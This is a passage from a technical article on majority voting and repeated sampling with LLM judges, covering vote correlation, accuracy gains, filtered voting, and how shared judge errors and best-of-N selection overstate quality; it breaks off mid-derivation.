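$$P(S = j) = \binom{k}{j}\frac{\mathrm{B}(j+\alpha,\; k-j+\beta)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)}$$

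where $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function. Adding this up over every $j$ above $k/2$ gives the accuracy of the majority.

For the invented judge, $\alpha$ is about 0.82 and $\beta$ about 0.26. With three votes, the model predicts an accuracy of 77.7%, which is much closer to the true figure of 79.6% than the 85.5% predicted under independence. The model isn't exact because three separate groups of items don't follow a beta distribution.

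The beta-binomial model did even better on real votes. On LLMBar, its median prediction error was 0.008, compared with 0.078 when assuming independence. On PandaLM, a broader set of 894 pairs, the errors were 0.004 and 0.093. No beta-binomial prediction was off by more than 0.02.

This is strong evidence against independence but weaker evidence for the beta distribution in particular, because Yang and colleagues estimated $\rho$ from the same votes whose accuracy they then predicted. Also, when $\rho$ is around 0.95, almost any model that includes the correlation will correctly predict that extra votes change very little.

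Ignoring the correlation also makes results look more certain than they are. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated AI classifications to estimate what share of items belonged to a category. With independent verdicts, confidence intervals based on the majority vote contained the true share 95% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, they contained it only 40% of the time, because the calculation treats the majority's labels as correct. A beta-binomial model raised this to 75%.

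### Two calls per item

The beta-binomial model has to assume a shape for the distribution of $q$. Liu worked out what a developer can conclude without such an assumption, using only two calls on each item of a labelled test set. Each item then falls into one of three categories: both verdicts correct, both wrong, or exactly one correct. Three votes are guaranteed to be more accurate than one if

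$$P(\text{exactly one correct}) > 2\,P(\text{both wrong})$$

Let $b$ be the chance that a second call on the same item is right when the first was wrong. The inequality holds exactly when $b$ is above one half.

The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. On a single item, three votes beat one by $q(1-q)(2q-1)$. Weight each item by $1-q$, its chance of producing a wrong verdict. The weighted average of $q$ is then $b$, and the weighted average of $q^2$ is at least $b^2$, since the mean of a square is never below the square of the mean. The gain over the whole test set is therefore

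$$E[q(1-q)(2q-1)] \;\geq\; (1-\mu)\,b\,(2b-1)$$

and the right-hand side is positive when $b > \tfrac{1}{2}$. Since $b = \mu(1-\rho)$, the condition can also be written as

$$\rho < 1 - \frac{1}{2\mu}$$

For a judge with 76% accuracy, $\rho$ must be below 0.34. Even for a nearly perfect judge, $\rho$ must be below 0.5, so none of the LLMBar judges whose correlations appear above could meet this condition.

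Failing the test doesn't mean that votes won't help. The invented judge fails it, because exactly one verdict is correct on 18.9% of items and both are wrong on 14.6%, yet three votes raise its accuracy by 3.6 points. Other judges with the same accuracy and the same correlation would give the same two-call results on average but respond very differently to more votes:

| Judge (all with μ = 0.76 and ρ = 0.48) | 3 votes | Unlimited |
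|---|---|---|
| q = 1 on 60.4% of items, 0.39 on the rest | 74.0% | 60.4% |
| The invented judge | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| q = 0.88 on 86.8% of items, 0 on the rest | 83.1% | 86.8% |

The top and bottom rows are the worst and best cases that Liu's proof allows for three votes. They differ by 9 points with three votes and by 26 points in the limit of many votes, so two calls predict the result of a few votes much better than the result of a very large number.

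Liu tested the method on the two yes/no tasks from the previous section, QNLI and the duplicate Quora questions (QQP). Three small models answered 8,192 items from each task five times, at temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2. None of the 18 combinations of model, task and temperature passes the test on the estimated accuracies and correlations, although several gained one to three points from voting.

Liu then used development data to choose two setups that should pass, and tested each on 6,144 new draws. One was Llama 3.1-8B at temperature 2 on longer QQP pairs. Exactly one of its two verdicts was correct on 2,310 draws, and both were wrong on 966, a ratio of about 2.4. After allowing for sampling error, this guaranteed a gain of at least 0.70 points from three votes. The gain measured with a third call on 1,024 of the draws was 3.22 points. The other setup was the randomly reworded QNLI prompt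 from the previous section, which gained from voting but still did worse than a single call with the plain prompt. Liu's method guaranteed it a gain of at least 0.72 points, and the gain measured with a third call was 4.65 points.

Two calls can also show that voting isn't worthwhile. Three votes can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree, because $q(1-q)(2q-1)$ never exceeds $q(1-q)$ in absolute value. With Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2, the two calls disagreed on only 51 of the 8,192 QNLI items. After allowing for sampling error and for the number of setups tested, Liu could rule out a gain of more than 0.46 points from three votes or 0.47 from five.

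A forecast, unlike a guarantee, requires an assumption about the distribution of $q$. Liu fitted a model in which item difficulty follows a bell curve. Across the 18 combinations, its accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 0.21 points for three votes and 0.22 for five. These errors are slightly understated because the calls used for fitting were among those used for checking. An alternative model that makes $q$ as spread out as the data allow always overestimated accuracy, by more than a point on average, so the assumed shape matters.

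The bell-curve model also predicts how quickly the benefit of combining votes shrinks as $\rho$ rises. For a judge with 70% accuracy, the predicted accuracy of five combined votes is 81.3% at $\rho = 0.05$, 76.6% at $\rho = 0.2$, 72.1% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 70.3% at $\rho = 0.8$.

### Lower correlation at higher temperature

Raising the temperature lowered the correlation in all six model-task pairs, though by very different amounts. The gains in the table come from taking five votes instead of one at the same temperature.

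| Task and model | One call, T = 0.2 | One call, T = 2 | ρ, T = 0.2 | ρ, T = 2 | Gain, T = 0.2 | Gain, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, Llama 3.1-8B | 80.7% | 75.5% | 0.88 | 0.42 | +0.08 | +2.47 |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini | 83.0% | 80.2% | 0.87 | 0.52 | +0.08 | +1.98 |
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 83.9% | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0.87 | 0.23 | −0.06 | +2.57 |
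| QQP, Phi-4-mini | 70.6% | 71.0% | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.32 |
| QQP, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 80.9% | 0.97 | 0.86 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

For Llama on QQP, five votes are worth 1.1 independent ones at temperature 0.2 and 2.6 at temperature 2. But the high-temperature vote still did worse than a single low-temperature call (see the previous section).

The same happened on QNLI. Llama was right about 78% of the time with five votes at temperature 2, and 81% with one call at temperature 0.2. For Phi-4-mini, the figures were about 82% and 83%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between the two options was within measurement error on both tasks. Only Phi-4-mini on QQP did better with five votes at the higher temperature, by less than a point. So in these experiments, lower correlation mostly meant that the judge had become noisier, and voting recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the noise. All of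 these were short yes/no answers, and judges that write out their reasoning may behave differently.

### What the correlation leaves out

A judge can be accurate even if its repeated verdicts are highly correlated. Suppose a judge is always right on 95% of items and always wrong on the other 5%. Its correlation is exactly 1, because one verdict on an item fully determines the next, so a thousand votes are no more accurate than one, which is right 95% of the time. A judge that is right with probability $q = 0.6$ on every item has a correlation of 0, so each vote adds independent information, but it needs about 65 votes to match the accuracy of a single verdict from the first judge.

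If the correlation is near 1, more votes from this judge, used in the same way, will barely change its accuracy. A low correlation doesn't mean that more votes will help, since the correlation is also 0 for a judge with $q = 0.4$ on every item, which gets less accurate with more votes. For a judge that is never wrong, $\rho$ is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the variance in the correctness of the verdicts, which is zero.

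The correlation also depends on both the judge and the test set. Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 had a correlation of 0.52 on QNLI and 0.70 on QQP. Which items a test set includes can matter even more. If a developer tested the invented judge without the 15% of items it usually gets wrong, its correlation would drop from 0.48 to 0.12, and the ceiling on its effective votes would rise from about 2 to about 8. The developer might then pay for many votes per answer and find that they help much less once those items appear in use.

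Because $\rho$ measures correctness, it can be calculated only on items with known answers. Without labels, a developer can measure only how quickly the judge's majority settles. Yagubyan measured this with the 50 repeated comparisons per question described earlier, by drawing smaller sets of votes from the 50 and checking how often their majority matched that of the full set. On average, 11 votes were enough to match it 95% of the time, and questions with very unstable verdicts needed 15. These figures are slightly optimistic because the smaller sets are part of the 50. A stable majority can also be wrong. On an item with $q = 0.1$, the majority settles on the wrong verdict after very few votes.

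## How much accuracy extra votes have added

On test sets with known answers, extra votes have usually added zero to about three percentage points of accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first few votes. These tests favour repeated sampling because nobody had selected or trained the responses to score well with the judge.

### The best results for plain voting

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a judge to reason at length about whether a solution to a competition mathematics problem reaches the right answer. They tested it on the AIME, a US competition with 30 problems a year. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem and 64 verdicts on each solution. Majority voting raised the judge's accuracy from 94.5% to 97.5% on the 2024 problems, which removed more than half of its errors. On the 2025 problems, accuracy levelled off at about 96.0%.

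Shi and Jin attribute the remaining errors to a bias in the model that more votes can't remove. After 64 votes, the judge still got 4% of the 1,920 solutions from 2025 wrong, or about 77. The errors were unevenly spread. On one problem, which the policy solved 67% of the time, the judge failed on 17 of the 64 solutions. With only 30 problems a year, a few like this can shift the result noticeably. The 2024 figure is probably slightly too favorable, because Shi and Jin used those problems to choose the final version of the judge.

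Voting added much less accuracy than training did. Reinforcement learning on labelled solutions raised the same model's accuracy from 62.5% to 94.5%, while the judge's written reasoning grew longer.

Older results can overstate the benefit of extra votes because they include the benefit of having a judge at all. Zhang and colleagues used 32 votes per answer to select among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to GSM8K problems. The share of problems solved rose to 93.4%, from 73% for a single answer with no judge. Their results on college mathematics allow a rough estimate of what the extra votes added. A single answer was right 47.6% of the time, and the answer selected from 32 candidates, with 32 votes on each, was right 56.1% of the time. Selecting with a scalar reward model reached 53.0%, and their judge, a generative verifier, could beat that with one verdict per answer. So at most about 3 of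 the 8.5 percentage points came from the other 31 votes.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of votes on GSM8K. Accuracy rose with the number of votes for all three sizes of judge they trained, and two votes were enough to beat a single verdict at temperature 0. With the same number of votes, all three judges beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that they had prompted but not trained to judge.

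Liu and colleagues tested repeated sampling on more general questions, using a judge with 27 billion parameters called DeepSeek-GRM. On each call it writes the criteria it will apply, then a critique of the answers, then a score for each. The table gives overall scores on four sets of questions in which the judge must pick the best answer. All the judges in the table started from Gemma-2-27B.

| Judge | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
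|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM before reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 69.3 | – |
| Standard AI judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| CLoud (written critique, numerical score) | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |

DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose by 2.7 points when the number of samples increased from one to eight, and by another 0.4 points when it increased from eight to 32. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's accuracy with one sample but nearly doubled the gain from using eight.

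These gains are smaller when measured against a single verdict at temperature 0. The samples were drawn at temperature 0.5, while a single verdict from DeepSeek-GRM at temperature 0 scores 69.9. Eight samples add 0.7 points to that score, and 32 add 1.1. Most of the gain comes from Reward Bench, one of the four test sets, where the score rose from 86.0 to 88.5. It rose by 0.6 on two others and not at all on the fourth. A developer who already runs the judge at temperature 0 should expect these smaller gains, because part of the larger figure only makes up for accuracy lost by sampling at temperature 0.5.

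The gains from voting also level off early for more recent reasoning judges. Peng and colleagues sampled repeated votes at temperature 1 from six models released in 2025 and 2026, on a fifth of their benchmark. The first three to five votes gave most of the improvement, which was larger for coding sessions than for research reports. Small gains are hard to detect in this test because the same judge's single-vote score on the coding part typically varied between runs by 0.25 to 1.08 points, depending on the model.

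### Matching the judge's own majority

Some recommended vote counts aren't based on accuracy. Yagubyan's figure of 11 votes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* is how many it took to match the majority of the judge's own 50 verdicts 95% of the time on average. A single vote matched it 86.6% of the time, and three votes about 90%. Questions differed widely. On the 14 with the most stable verdicts, three votes were enough for 95%. The other 15 needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 votes didn't reach 95%, presumably because the simulation could draw the same vote more than once.

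Yagubyan counts an outcome as "incorrect" if it differs from the majority of 50 votes, and estimates that a 100-question test would have 13.6 incorrect outcomes with one vote per question and about 5 with 11. But the study had no answer key, so it couldn't measure how often the majority was right. The two judges' majorities differed on 7 of the 29 questions. At most one majority can be right on each of these, yet more votes would bring each judge closer to its own majority.

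For the invented judge from the previous sections, the table shows how often a vote matches the majority verdict the judge would reach with unlimited samples, and how often the vote is right.

| Votes | Matches its own majority | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 79.6% |
| 9 | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85.0% |

Most of the difference comes from the 15% of items with $q = 0.1$, where the vote quickly settles on the wrong verdict. Reproducibility still has some value, since a ranking of models shouldn't change whenever someone reruns the test. But a developer who picks $k$ this way learns only when the verdict has settled, not whether it is correct.

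### What separates large gains from small ones

Extra votes can only change the result on items where the judge's calls disagree. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature 0. All ten verdicts agreed on 40 of the prompts, so more votes would almost never change the outcome there. On the other ten, about a third of the pairs of runs disagreed. The disagreement rate across all 50 prompts was 6.4%. By the bound in the previous section, three votes could raise or lower accuracy by only about 3 points.

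Extra votes add little accuracy if the scores stay nearly the same, even when the written reasoning differs. CLoud, which gained only 0.3 points from eight samples, writes a critique, and a separate part of the model then turns it into a score. Liu and colleagues found that its critiques varied a lot between samples but its scores hardly did.

The disagreements also have to favour the right verdict. Whether they do probably depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. The coding sessions in Peng and colleagues' benchmark average 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the research reports, and the evidence for one requirement may lie in several places. A judge can easily overlook a step on one call and find it on the next, which may be why voting helped more on the coding sessions. Other mistakes come from the standard that the judge applies. Peng and colleagues read the errors of leading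 models and found that the judges mainly either accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement or added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. A judge that reads a requirement too loosely is likely to do so on most calls.

A large gain from voting can reflect low starting accuracy. With DeepSeek-GRM, for example, much of the gain only made up for accuracy lost to sampling. Liu's test, which uses two calls per labelled item, can show in advance whether voting could add much accuracy.

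### Filtering and weighting the samples

A plain vote counts every sample equally. If some samples are more trustworthy than others, a developer can discard the weaker ones before voting or give them less weight. Suppose a filter keeps each correct verdict on an item with probability $a$ and each wrong one with probability $b$. The share of correct verdicts among those it keeps is

$$q' = \frac{aq}{aq + b(1-q)}$$

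This multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by $a/b$. If the filter keeps correct verdicts twice as often as wrong ones, an item with $q = 0.4$ moves to about 0.57, so the majority verdict becomes more likely to be right than wrong. More votes alone can't do this, because they leave $q$ unchanged. An item with $q = 0.1$ moves only to 0.18, and the filter would have to keep correct verdicts more than nine times as often as wrong ones to raise it above 0.5. The same formula applies to weighted voting if $a$ and $b$ are the average weights of correct and wrong verdicts.

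The filter therefore has to distinguish right from wrong verdicts on the same item. If it drops samples at random, $a = b$ and nothing improves. If it makes the same errors as the judge, it may keep wrong verdicts more often than right ones and lower $q$ further.

Liu and colleagues built such a filter for DeepSeek-GRM. They collected samples of the judge's criteria and critiques on questions with known best answers, labelled each sample by whether its scores put the best answer first, and trained a second 27-billion-parameter model to predict that label. This model then rates all $k$ samples, and only the highest-rated ones count toward the vote. Keeping half of the samples raised the overall score from 70.6 under plain voting to 72.0 with eight samples, and from 71.0 to 72.8 with 32. Filtered voting with eight samples therefore scored higher than plain voting with 32. The filter takes little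 compute to run because it outputs a number without writing any text.

Using a filter mattered more than how many samples it kept. Out of 32 samples, keeping only the highest-rated one gave 71.5, keeping eight gave 72.7 and keeping 16 gave 72.8. The highest-rated sample alone beat a vote among all 32, but averaging several highly rated samples added about another point. The filter also makes mistakes, and when it keeps only one sample, there are no others to offset them.

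Most of the new information comes from the labels used to train the filter, and there may be better ways to use labels. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model from the same starting model. On PPE Correctness, a set of questions with checkable answers, it scored 66.7 in a single pass, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 60.4 with 32 plain votes and 63.2 with the filter. On RMB, another of the test sets, the scalar model scored 57.9 and the filtered votes scored 70.3. The filtered vote was therefore the better general judge, but the simpler scalar model was more accurate on checkable questions and needed only one pass.

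Signals that need no labels have had smaller effects on judges. Weighting votes by the probability of the verdict token raised the standard AI judge's score in Liu and colleagues' comparison from 67.6 to 68.1 with eight samples. Reasoning length is another such signal, at least for solving problems. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that starts several solutions in parallel, stops the rest when the first three have finished reasoning, and takes a vote among those three. The method beat a plain majority vote that used the same amount of reasoning. It works only if shorter reasoning is more often right, and a judge that overlooks an error may well finish sooner than one that finds it.

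### More solutions or more verdicts

When the goal is to solve a problem, the compute used for verdicts could instead generate more solutions. Singhi and colleagues compared the two approaches using equal amounts of compute. In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and a version of the same model trained as a judge gave up to 32 verdicts on each solution. The alternative was self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer and needs no judge.

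At equal compute, self-consistency was better than the judge at low budgets. With 32 verdicts per solution, the judge matched self-consistency using a quarter of the solutions, but that comparison leaves out the compute used for the verdicts. By the formula given earlier, four solutions with 32 verdicts each take as much compute as 260 solutions with none. The table shows how much more compute the judge needed to match self-consistency, and then to reach its reported improvement.

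| Model and test | To match | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA (science) | – | 2.5% at 256× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | almost doubled at 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

Extra verdicts become worthwhile once self-consistency stops improving, which for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH happened at around 128 solutions. Beyond that point, more solutions leave the most common answer unchanged, but a judge can still pick out a correct answer that few solutions reach. This explains why the judge helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. The smaller gains in the table are uncertain, since the GPQA test had only 64 problems and a 2.5% improvement there amounts to one or two problems.

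Better judges lower the threshold. To reach the same result, the trained judge needed as little as a sixteenth of the compute that the same model needed with only a prompt. QwQ-32B also needed relatively little extra compute, although it had no special training as a judge. It was the only model in the comparison that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning.

Once a compute budget is large enough to include verdicts, most of any increase should still go to sampling more solutions. Singhi and colleagues estimated that the best number of solutions grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of verdicts per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, a developer would sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and take about 2.5 times as many verdicts on each.

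The two methods can also work together. Shi and Jin group solutions by their final answer and choose the answer $a$ with the highest value of

$$r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{N_a M + 1}$$

Here $r_a$ is the average verdict on solutions that end in $a$, $N$ is the total number of solutions, $N_a$ is the number that end in $a$, $M$ is the number of verdicts per solution, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. With 64 solutions and 16 verdicts each, the penalty is $0.41\alpha$ for an answer that one solution reached and $0.02\alpha$ for an answer that 20 solutions reached. A rare answer therefore needs clearly better verdicts to be chosen. On AIME 2025, this method raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter solver from 54.2% to 70.0% with 16 times the compute, and to 83.3% with even more compute.

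Self-consistency and this combined method both need final answers that a program can compare. Proofs and essays have no such answers, so the finding that extra solutions are the better use of limited compute doesn't apply to them.

### Several short verdicts or one long one

A developer could instead spend the tokens for extra votes on one longer verdict. The closest tests that compare equal numbers of tokens use models that carry out tasks or solve problems, not judges. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma3 12B worked through a long task turn by turn. On each turn it either reasoned in writing once or took a majority vote over as many direct answers as the same number of tokens allowed. The vote was only slightly better than a single direct answer and far worse than written reasoning. If a step needs intermediate results that the model can only work out in writing, every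 direct answer lacks them.

Longer reasoning isn't always better, however. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that independent solutions did better than a chain of solutions in which each built on the previous ones. Together, the two results suggest letting a model reason fully on each call and repeating the call from scratch, rather than asking it to keep revising one answer.

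Whether long reasoning helps a judge seems to depend on the task. The judge in *Heimdall* became much more accurate at checking mathematics as training lengthened its reasoning, although the training also changed other things. On general questions, the evidence is against long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored lower on 300 Reward Bench items than a smaller model that Liu and colleagues had trained as a judge. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons when the score was the mean over the verdict's token probabilities. That score takes one very short call, so it is a sensible baseline to try before making many long ones.

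Repeated calls to a small judge can also match a larger judge. On Reward Bench, 32 votes from DeepSeek-GRM were about as accurate as one verdict from a 671-billion-parameter model with similar training. Using the smaller model this way may not save compute, because the larger model uses only part of its network for each token.

Some developers cut costs by asking about several requirements in one call. Peng and colleagues found that this did little harm on research reports, but on coding sessions every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five requirements, often by ten points or more. Voting added far less accuracy than that in most of the experiments above. So if a developer can make five calls to check five requirements on a long coding session, it is probably better to check each requirement once than to check all five together five times and take a vote.

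## Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error, and what selection does with it

The gains in the previous section come from test sets with answer keys, which are usually missing in everyday use. Agreement among a judge's repeated verdicts shows only that random error is small. It cannot reveal an error that the verdicts share, because shared error has no effect on how much they differ. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers also favours the ones that the judge overrates.

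### True quality, shared error and random error

Suppose a judge scores the same answer $k$ times, and write score $i$ as

$$s_i = t + c + u_i$$

Here $t$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is the shared error, and $u_i$ is the random error of call $i$, which averages zero. For pass/fail verdicts, $t$ is 1 or 0 and $t + c$ is the acceptance rate $p$, so a wrong answer that the judge passes 90% of the time has $c = 0.9$.

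The mean score is $\bar{s} = t + c + \bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the $k$ random errors. Across many answers, the variance of its error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}$$

The spread among the scores behaves differently. Score $i$ differs from the mean by

$$s_i - \bar{s} = u_i - \bar{u}$$

because $t$ and $c$ cancel. The usual estimate of variance, $\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2$, therefore equals $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ on average, however large the shared error is.

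Two invented judges each give 32 scores per answer. The first has $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 0.04$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 1$, and the second has $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 0.64$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 0.1$. The second judge looks far more reliable because its scores for the same answer have a tenth of the variance. But the error variance of its mean score is 0.643, about nine times the first judge's 0.071.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses this model for panels of different judges, where $c$ is the error all members share. The algebra also applies to repeated samples of one judge, which all have that judge's $c$, but the paper's experiments didn't cover that case.

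### One set of scores, two explanations

More calls or better statistics can't get around this problem. Afrin and Shihab prove it in a few lines. Choose any quantity $h$ that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

$$s_i = (t + h) + (c - h) + u_i$$

Every score stays the same, and so does every statistic computed from the scores, including their spread and correlations. If $h$ equals the shared error, the new version describes a judge with no shared error, and it fits the scores just as well as the original.

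Suppose a judge's mean score settles at 0.9 for answer A and 0.6 for answer B. A may be better, or B may be better and the judge overrates A because of its confident tone. Further calls would give the same two means in either case. With pass/fail verdicts, the true value can only be 0 or 1, which limits the choice of $h$, but the ambiguity remains because an acceptance rate of 0.9 could come from a right answer that the judge sometimes fails or a wrong one that it usually passes.

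Telling a shared error from a correct verdict requires more information or an assumption. One could assume that the judge is right more often than not on every item, so that its majority verdict is always correct given enough samples. But this assumes that there are no items on which voting fails.

Logical contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as one claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and another that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is false. The rate at which this happens is therefore a lower bound on the rate at which both models accept a false claim.

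The check misses a judge that is consistently wrong. A model that wrongly accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" doesn't contradict itself, so its two verdicts have the same form as a correct pair. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts can't show how often this happens. In their tests of 15 open-weight models, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, but the check could certify only 2% to 11%. The same logic applies to two samples from one judge.

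### How often consistent answers are wrong

Agreement is still some evidence of correctness. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, each in its original form and in three altered versions. From their counts, 5.8% of high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Yet 60% of all wrong answers were in the high-consistency group, because that group was much larger. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Keeping only high-consistency answers would have reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

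These models were answering questions, not grading answers, and the altered versions test more than repeated sampling does. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) isolates the effect of sampling by defining a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning, in all 15 random samples. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a detector based on the variety of the samples had an AUROC of 0.88 on other errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The 0.46 makes sense because wrong answers that never vary look safer to the detector than right answers that sometimes do.

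In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. The models shared 58% of their error variance. Zerhoudi estimated this shared error for each question from the human answers in seven countries, then subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the disagreement between the models didn't change, because the correction subtracted the same number from each model's estimate.

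Disagreement between the models predicted some errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 for estimates about one country and 0.87 for differences between two countries. An error that is the same in both countries cancels in the difference, so disagreement can detect a larger share of the remaining error. The spread of a single model's repeated samples was a much weaker signal. For five of the six models, it predicted errors in the model's estimated differences with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for disagreement between models on the same estimates.

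### Penalising disagreement and taking the lowest score

Some developers try to protect against overrated answers by distrusting scores that vary. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls variance across a group of reward models the predominant measure of uncertainty in this field. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes two rules for combining a group's scores. One subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean score, and the other uses the lowest score.

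Applied to repeated scores from one judge, a penalty with weight $w$ gives

$$\bar{s} - \frac{w}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

The penalty depends only on $u$. It can help when some answers get much noisier scores than others, since a high mean from scattered scores is more likely to be luck. But it doesn't protect against an answer that the judge overrates on every call, because that answer's scores have little spread and so incur little or no penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states the necessary assumption that the error in a reward never exceeds some function of the measured uncertainty. This assumption fails when the shared error is large and the spread is small.

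For pass/fail verdicts, the penalty often leaves the ranking unchanged. If a share $m$ of the verdicts pass an answer, their variance is $m(1-m)$ and the penalised score is $m - wm(1-m)$. For any $w$ up to 1, this score rises with $m$, so it ranks the answers as the plain mean does. A larger $w$ can push disputed answers below ones that every call rejects, but an answer that every call passes still comes first, even if it is wrong.

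Taking the lowest of several scores works as long as at least one of them isn't too high. Different judges may meet this condition if one of them doesn't fall for a loophole. With samples of one judge, the lowest score is $t + c$ plus the lowest of the random errors, so it still includes all of $c$. If the random errors are equally large for all answers, the rule lowers every score by about the same amount and ranks the answers less precisely than the mean does, because it depends on a single extreme draw.

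Failing a proof after a single objection can be valuable when a judge rarely notices an error but is nearly always right when it does. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found this pattern in mathematical proofs, where majority voting was "basically ineffective" but the single-objection rule improved the results. Suppose each call independently has a 10% chance of finding the flaw in a wrong proof. A majority vote almost always passes the proof, but the chance that 32 calls all pass it is $0.9^{32}$, or 3%. *DeepSeekMath-V2* used a similarly strict test, stopping early only when a proof passed all 64 verdicts.

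The strict rule helps catch flaws that calls rarely find, but it has two limits. If the judge wrongly objects to a correct proof on 2% of calls, the rule rejects that proof 48% of the time when the developer makes 32 calls. And a flawed proof still passes if no call ever finds the flaw, however many calls the developer makes.

### Why the selected answer is usually overrated

If all N answers in best-of-N selection were equally good, the winner would be the one with the largest judge error in its favour. When quality varies, the winner tends to be better than average, but its error is still likely to be favourable, because a favourable error helps an answer win. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

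Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a related setting. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. More questions reduced the noise because it came from having too few of them, but more verdicts from one judge reduce only the random part of its error.

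An error that is the same for every answer to a question doesn't affect which answer is selected, just as it cancels in GRPO. Selection depends only on how the judge ranks the answers to one question, so a judge can look good overall and still be of little use for selection. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the average quality is about 0.74. The judge's scores may still correlate well with quality across a whole dataset if it can tell easy questions from hard ones.

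Choosing from a larger group is also harder than comparing two answers, because each extra candidate is another chance for the judge to overrate a flawed answer. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one verified run from among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time.

### A bound on the overstatement

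Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much the winner's score exceeds its true quality. Let $e_j$ be the error in the mean score of answer $j$, measured relative to the judge's average error on that question, and let $v$ be its variance. For repeated samples of one judge,

$$v = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}$$

The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the N errors, so it is enough to bound that one. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. In symbols, for every $\theta > 0$,

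$$E\left[e^{\theta e_j}\right] \leq e^{\theta^2 v/2}$$

The exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all N exponentials. The exponential of an average is also never larger than the average of the exponentials. Together, these facts give

$$e^{\theta E[\max_j e_j]} \leq E\left[e^{\theta \max_j e_j}\right] \leq \sum_{j=1}^{N} E\left[e^{\theta e_j}\right] \leq N e^{\theta^2 v/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\theta$ gives

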